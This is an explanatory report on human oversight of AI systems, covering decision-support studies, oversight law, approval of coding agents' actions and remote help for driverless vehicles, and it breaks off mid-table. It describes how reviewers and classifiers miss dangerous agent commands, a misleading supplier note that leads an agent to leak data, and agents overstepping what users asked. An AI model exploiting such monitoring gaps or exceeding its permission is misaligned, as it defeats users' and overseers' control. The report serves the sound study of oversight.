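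On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The results varied greatly between experiments and depended largely on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and others that used the same interface for several tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

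The first block of the heart-sound experiment shows how human review can lower accuracy. The system classified about 90% of the sounds correctly, while participants who saw its advice classified about 81% correctly. Even if they corrected none of the system's errors, they must have rejected nearly 10% of its correct recommendations. If they corrected every error, they must have rejected about 21% of the correct ones. The same participants later accepted too much bad advice.

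This problem will probably become more common as AI systems improve and more of them outperform their reviewers. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones might help physicians more, but the trial shows that access to a better system does not automatically improve people's decisions.

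In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. This casts some doubt on Dratsch's suggestion to display probabilities. One possible reason is that people cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one until they have learned how the system performs. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

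Among results with AI explanations, people and AI together tended to do better than whichever of the two did better alone when participants received feedback (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48), and did worse when participants did not (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). The estimate with feedback is compatible with no benefit, and none of the experiments varied only feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Still, the reanalysis is a reason to be cautious about applying the average of these experiments to professionals who have worked with a system for years and learned how their cases ended.

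Feedback may also hurt reviewers' performance when errors are rare, as it did in the visual search experiments. A reviewer who keeps finding out that the AI was right may become less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Advice that discriminates

People sometimes follow bad advice even when someone has told them what is wrong with it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. They first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which players could repay money they had been lent. They used the results to train models to predict how well a person would perform as an employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender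 and nationality among other inputs, while the "fair" models left those two out.

Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or none. They earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used these models that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

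The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic models. The fair models reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German participants favoured German applicants and Italian participants favoured Italian ones, and they overrode fair recommendations in line with these preferences. In an earlier account of the project, the JRC's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored" AI advice. Both accounts can be true if participants rarely followed either kind of model but followed both equally often.

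Participants knew about the bias, so failing to notice it cannot be the only reason they failed. Many failed at a later step in the review, the decision to act. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment's pay may have had a similar influence, because it rewarded participants for choosing high performers but not for equal treatment.

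### Where AI advice has improved screening

The strongest evidence for people working with AI comes from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University.

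According to Sánchez, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the number of readings fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that come to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's preset criterion that AI support should not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it does not establish that AI lowered the rate. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of women without cancer received a correct negative result in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis,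 which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination. Radiologists who used the AI viewer first read the images without any marks from the software. If a radiologist found nothing suspicious but the software rated the examination highly suspicious, an alert showed where to look. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the alert.

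These alerts appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 ended in a diagnosis, compared with the one genuine alarm in 1,000 calculated earlier for a very rare event, so radiologists had good reason to take each alert seriously. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the proportion of women recalled for further tests was no higher with AI.

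PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. The software tagged more than half of examinations as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before reading the images. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Their results held up under several alternative analyses, but such corrections are less reliable than random assignment. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

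Eisemann and colleagues' radiologists made their own judgement first, as did half of the participants in the heart-sound study, but the radiologists' results were much better. One difference is that their software worked and its maker monitored its predictions throughout the study. The Swedish and German results therefore show what people can achieve with a working system, while Schlicker and colleagues examined what happens when a system fails. A faulty system could still mislead radiologists in a screening programme.

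The arrangement of the work also matters. In the German study, an alert can only prompt a radiologist to look again at an examination already passed as clear. If the radiologist accepts a wrong alert, the case goes to a conference of at least three radiologists, who can still decide not to recall the woman. In the heart-sound task, by contrast, accepting a wrong recommendation produced a wrong diagnosis. The mammography alert also marks a particular place in the image, which makes it quick to check. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI helps more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer can take nearly as much reasoning as finding one. No trial has tested that explanation directly.

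The "normal" tag lacks these protections. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Much of the difference may be appropriate, because most tagged examinations were normal. But a cancer with a "normal" tag is in the same position as the unflagged cancers in the eye-tracking study. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, but the number they missed will be known only after years of follow-up.

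ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, kept the AI's result from the radiologists while they read, so that it could not influence their first judgement. Any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. This design requires more work than a system that reduces the number of readings.

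### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed tools?

The law often treats human review as a safeguard in itself. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such requirements can make matters worse. In his view, people cannot reliably provide the oversight these rules expect. The rules still make a flawed tool seem acceptable without fixing it, and they let agencies and suppliers blame the overseer when the tool causes harm.

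Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

His concern about false reassurance has some support. The In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI* reports growing evidence that people are more comfortable with AI decisions when a human takes part, whatever that person contributes. It gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where doctors approve treatment plans from an AI tool. Patients may trust the plans more because a doctor has signed them, even if the doctor cannot explain them or has no authority to change them.

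The EDPS gives an example of review without authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

People who review individual cases also cannot see some failures, however much authority they have. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have calculated these figures.

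An institution can calculate how often its reviewers and the system disagree, and may be able to detect a change in the system without knowing the right answers. In the earlier example, a fall in the system's accuracy from 90% to 60% raised disagreement with the reviewer from 26% to 44%. The change was easy to miss over ten cases, but over 1,000 cases it means about 440 disagreements instead of 260, far more than chance would explain. This only works if reviewers record their own judgement before they see the advice. Judging first can therefore help an organisation detect a failing system even if it doesn't make the reviewer more accurate. It takes more time, but Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

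The Swedish trial suggests that human oversight can pass the test Green sets, because it provides the kind of evidence he asks for in support of a particular division of work between radiologists and software. But recruiting its participants took 20 months, and its final results appeared more than three years after recruitment ended. Few public agencies could run a trial of over 100,000 people before adopting a tool, so a strict version of Green's rule would keep many tools out of use, which he might well accept.

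Another reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. The In-Mind article criticises the AI Act for concentrating on risk reduction and overlooking benefits such as transparency and contestability (the ability of someone affected by a decision to challenge it). Even if a public review has approved a tool in general, a family wrongly refused a benefit by that tool needs an official who can hear its objection, look at its circumstances and reverse the decision.

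Letting people contest decisions also makes it easier for the reviewer to find errors, which is her hardest task, because the people affected can point them out. This helps least where the harm is hidden or cannot be undone. A rejected job applicant rarely learns how the system rated the other candidates, and a woman whose cancer was missed doesn't know there is anything to contest. The reviewer also needs the power that Ofqual's advisers lacked.

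Green's proposal is compatible with an effective right of appeal. After the JRC experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) called on organisations to combine individual review with fairer systems, clear rules on when to override them, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that show decision-makers their own performance and possible biases.

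### What the right to reject guarantees

If an AI system can only advise, no recommendation takes effect until a person accepts it. A named decision-maker with real authority can also explain a decision and change it. An organisation's procedures can guarantee both safeguards, but not that the person will recognise wrong advice.

To judge whether human review helps, an organisation has to measure how its own staff perform with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no advice. Without the no-advice condition, it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the difficulty of the cases, which was a problem in the mammography experiment. The right standard depends on what the organisation would realistically do otherwise. A clinic that would otherwise rely on its doctors should check that the advice does not make them worse. A company that would otherwise automate the decision should check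 that its reviewers fix more errors than they introduce, weighted by how serious each error is. Neither check would show how the same people respond to an error that appears once in 100,000 cases, because a test of practical size would probably contain no such error unless someone added one.

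## Approving the actions of AI agents

People who work with AI agents review actions, rather than answers as the doctors and recruiters in those experiments did. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a file system or an email account, to carry out a task in many steps. Most of the evidence on approving these steps concerns agents that write software, and much of it concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

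### How a permission prompt works

A language model can act only through tool calls, short texts that name a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to delete a folder. A conventional program around the model receives each tool call and decides whether to run it. In Claude Code, this program checks three kinds of rule in a fixed order. If a "deny" rule matches, the program blocks the action. If an "ask" rule matches, it shows the user a permission prompt, and if an "allow" rule matches, it runs the action without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction to the model such as "never delete anything" affects which actions it attempts but does not change which ones the program allows.

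When an AI agent asks before acting, the user can approve the action, reject it, or tell the agent not to ask about such actions again. The agent waits for the answer, so the user is a human in the loop in the strict sense. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or changed files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

### Why prompts multiply

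The number of prompts depends on how many actions the agent takes and what share of them need approval, so it grows when sessions get longer or one person runs several at once. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

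If four agents each need one approval a minute, they produce 240 prompts an hour. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with simulated requests in which the median decision took 16.3 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 38.6 seconds when the prompt included a log of the agent's earlier steps. At those speeds, one person would need 65 minutes to answer an hour's prompts, or more than two and a half hours with the log, and so could not keep up with the four agents.

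People respond to repeated approval prompts by reading them less carefully or turning them off, which researchers call approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

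Approval prompts can also fail to show what the user is approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

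### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of this on its own, because most commands are harmless. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, which is more than real users do. The contrast with plans does suggest that people engage more with a proposal they can understand. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another way to build the software, so the 39% does not measure how well people recognise danger. Measuring that requires showing people commands known to be dangerous.

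### A test with planted commands

Anthropic ran a study through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew it as a coding study and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

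The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second language model, instead of the user, judges the actions that simpler rules have not already settled. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Both therefore stopped the remaining 137.

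| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

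The smaller part of this shortfall comes from statistical dependence between the two safeguards, since people did worst on the commands that the classifier also missed. If the testers had stopped 13.6% of those commands as well, they would have caught about 16 instead of 6, for a total of 90.5%. A reviewer who misses six dangerous commands in seven adds little to a good classifier, even if the two make unrelated mistakes.

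The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The group that had answered 50 or more prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

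### How far the result carries

Anthropic assessed its own product in an article announcing it as the new default. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer whose live database was at risk might more carefully check a command to delete it. The article also does not report how often the classifier and the testers stopped harmless commands in this study.

In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had really gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

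In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's recorded history to do it. The user knows whether they meant to allow that, so a person could contribute more than 6 catches in 116 on mistakes of this kind. The planted commands could not test this because they were clearly dangerous to anyone.

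Because the study planted one dangerous command in each session, it doesn't show how often such commands appear in real use. It measured how often people stop a dangerous command once it appears, which isn't enough to estimate how many accidents auto mode prevents. If dangerous commands are rarer in ordinary work, the low-prevalence effect suggests that people there may miss an even larger share of them.

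Reviewers in two shorter experiments did much better. When shown an ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues' participants stopped 45% of unsafe requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. In both experiments, unsafe or excessive requests were common and nobody faced more than 18 prompts. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but 13.6% is evidently not a fixed limit on human performance.

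Reviewing a handful of requests with obvious stakes is a different job from reviewing the hundredth prompt of the afternoon. This may explain why Anthropic favours the classifier in general but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. One engineer in Vorwerck's article leaves auto mode for such work and verifies each tool call by hand. According to the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Incident Report*, a human reviewer refused a harmful contribution from an agent under test, but such cases were often close calls that depended on vigilance.

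In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan.

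### Approving plans instead of steps

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares academic proposals with commercial agents and finds that users often must either approve a stream of prompts or leave the decision to an automatic reviewer they have little or no control over. Alternatively, people can approve a plan at the start, which replaces many small decisions with one they can understand.

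*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a trip. An agent drafted a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

One plan combined two actions in one step, which made the agent leave out a transaction. None of the participants who had to accept this plan got a correct result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing made results worse when the plan was already perfect. In one such task, 89% to 95% of participants succeeded with the original plan, but 75% to 82% did when they could change it. Participants also tended to trust flawed plans that looked plausible.

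Approving a plan also cannot catch mistakes that the agent makes later, when carrying it out. In another task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. Only 3% to 6% of participants succeeded when they could not intervene during execution, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could. The experiment used older language models, which probably made more such mistakes than current ones, but the limit applies to any agent that can depart from its plan.

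A compromise is to add checkpoints during the task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints to minimise expected time, weighing the time each interruption takes against the work a user would have to redo if an error went unnoticed. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints. However, the study measured efficiency, and its model assumes that users can redo a step that went wrong. An irreversible action has to be checked before the agent takes it, even if the check makes the task take longer.

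### Asking only before irreversible actions

A simpler rule is for the agent to ask only before steps that would be hard to reverse. People already distinguish between requests this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Reviewers might stop more dangerous actions if they are asked to approve fewer actions, even if the filter that selects those actions makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer stops 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's study. If the agent asks about all 200 of its actions, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the reviewer stops 0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5%, or 8% of them. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only 20 actions but misses a tenth of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%, nearly twice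 as many. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study without human participants, similarly concludes that a policy can be less safe if it refers more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired.

Yan's experiment was less encouraging. For one group, a language model screened the actions first, reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 while still showing participants all seven excessive actions. Participants blocked only 54% of these, no better than the group that saw every prompt. However, sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so participants probably had little fatigue for the screening to reduce.

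A third group in that experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Most of them put off the decision, choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

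Any such rule also depends on software that recognises serious actions. Yan tested a classifier that used tools' names and descriptions to sort them by their consequences. When a simulated user had forbidden a whole category, such as deletion, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

### Evidence from outside the agent

Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A misleading note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so an approval request that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

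One proposed solution is a separate recorder that logs what the agent actually does and tracks which data went into which file, without ever relying on the agent's own account. Eighty volunteers, assigned to four versions of the prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
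| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the fullest prompt as with the ordinary one. They also took twice as long over each decision, reported a much heavier workload and refused a few more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. The benefit of combining them in one statement is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% credible interval that includes zero. The study was small and not preregistered. It did not compare the recorder's evidence with the same facts reported by the agent, so it does not show how much the recorder's independence from the agent matters.

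Anthropic uses a classifier to review agents' actions automatically. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, to keep the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included that material, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went too far.

Independent records can also be incomplete. In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on the monitor's statement would have been falsely reassured about the rest.

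### Auditing a sample afterwards

Another option is to let agents work and inspect some of the results later. Reviewers can then take their time and see what an action did instead of guessing its effect from the command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents said they checked the result once the agent had finished.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode by auditing sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may account for part of the gap. Because the audit covered only flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs in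 ordinary use.

A random sample would avoid the second problem, but it usually misses rare events. If 1 session in 1,000 includes a serious mistake, an auditor who reads 200 random sessions has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. An organisation can use a random sample to estimate how common minor problems are and a flagged sample to look for serious ones.

Audits suit actions that people can still reverse by the time an auditor reviews them. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's auto mode allows edits inside a project folder without running the classifier, because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file. If an agent deletes data that has no backup, an audit can establish who approved the command but cannot restore the data.

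## Taking over and giving remote help in real time

An AI agent can leave files unchanged while it waits for approval, but a car on a motorway keeps moving while a person works out what is wrong, so it is much harder to act before harm occurs. Companies that run automated vehicles rely on people in the vehicle to take over the driving, and on people at a distance to advise the vehicle while it continues to drive itself.

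### The steps of a handover

A handover succeeds only if four steps fit into the time before the vehicle reaches the hazard.

1. Detect the need. The automated system recognises that it is reaching a limit, for instance because roadworks have covered the lane markings. If it does not, the driver has to notice the problem unprompted.
2. Alert the driver with a sound, a vibration or a message on the display.
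3. Regain awareness. The driver looks up and works out where the other vehicles are, what the car is doing and why it needs help.
4. Act. The driver takes the wheel, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first steering or braking input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task. They were faster if the situation was urgent or if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Real takeovers may therefore be slower than simulated ones, since a driver on the road might go months before getting a first request.

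Some drivers also take much longer than average to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 940 metres in 26 seconds.

A driver who retakes the controls quickly may not yet understand the situation. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but generally made worse decisions. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

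UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, turns these steps into requirements for cars that keep their own lane on motorways. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The car must monitor whether the driver is available to respond. When the driver must take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving during a transition period. It must intensify the warning no later than four seconds after the demand begins. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe fault, it may begin to stop at once.

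Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, but some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed more than that. The regulation allows for such drivers by having the car stop if nobody takes over, though how safe this is depends on where it stops. A transition period is useful only if the car detects that it needs help.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the system and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

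The vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The alert to the operator therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

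Uber relied on the operator to notice the danger without an alert. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash.

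The operator was a human on the loop, and her job resembled the long watches in Mackworth's experiments. Her distraction was a serious personal failure, but an employer that asks people to watch a mostly competent system for hours should expect some of them to stop watching. Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

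### Advice from a distance

Driverless taxis and trucks have nobody on board to take over, so their operators use remote assistance. When a vehicle signals for help, a person elsewhere gives it advice but does not drive it, and the vehicle's software still determines what it does.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's reply described a typical exchange, in which a vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops and sends the remote agent a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, and the vehicle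 checks its surroundings again before it moves.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says that its agents do not watch vehicles continuously. A vehicle sends a request when more context might help, and software assigns it to an available agent with the right training. According to Waymo's reply, the answer arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time, and vehicles resolve the great majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem in Tempe because agents respond to specific questions instead of waiting for a rare danger to appear, but it depends on the vehicle detecting when it needs help.

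As a last resort, Tesla's remote operators can take direct control of a vehicle that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped vehicle to move forward at 2 mph to leave a lane on a fast road, but said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo's *Advice not control* reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if the agents are never idle, they can average at most about 1 minute 45 seconds per ride. This upper limit is useful because all seven companies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help.

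The report also criticises differences in latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established the corresponding limit for remote assistance. The companies reasonably reply that the vehicle itself avoids collisions while it waits for advice. When a vehicle has stopped and needs an answer to move, the wait for a free agent matters far more than latency.

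### What the right to reject advice protects against

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas, that shows a limit of that safeguard.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to wait. The vehicle sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

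The vehicle had behaved correctly until it received the advice. Its ability to reject advice protects against mistakes when the advice conflicts with something it can recognise, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It offers much less protection when the vehicle asks a factual question because it cannot answer it alone. To reject the "No", the vehicle would have needed enough confidence in its own assessment of the bus, and with that confidence it might not have asked. It would be safer to require more evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", since waiting unnecessarily behind a bus does little harm.

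Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. The agent was in Michigan, which rules out one of the report's main concerns, the use of overseas staff. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Remote staff can also help after an accident. When a Waymo vehicle struck a pupil near a curb in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to move out of the traffic lane, according to the NTSB. The pupil reported minor injuries. In both cases, one vehicle needed help while the rest of the fleet was working normally.

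### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic signals. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and takes its turn to cross. In some cases, the vehicle first sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service.

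The company gave its fullest account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in automated vehicles. In that filing, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency (SFMTA) wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. The following sequence draws on both documents.

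| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark, but Waymo's vehicles have little trouble with them |
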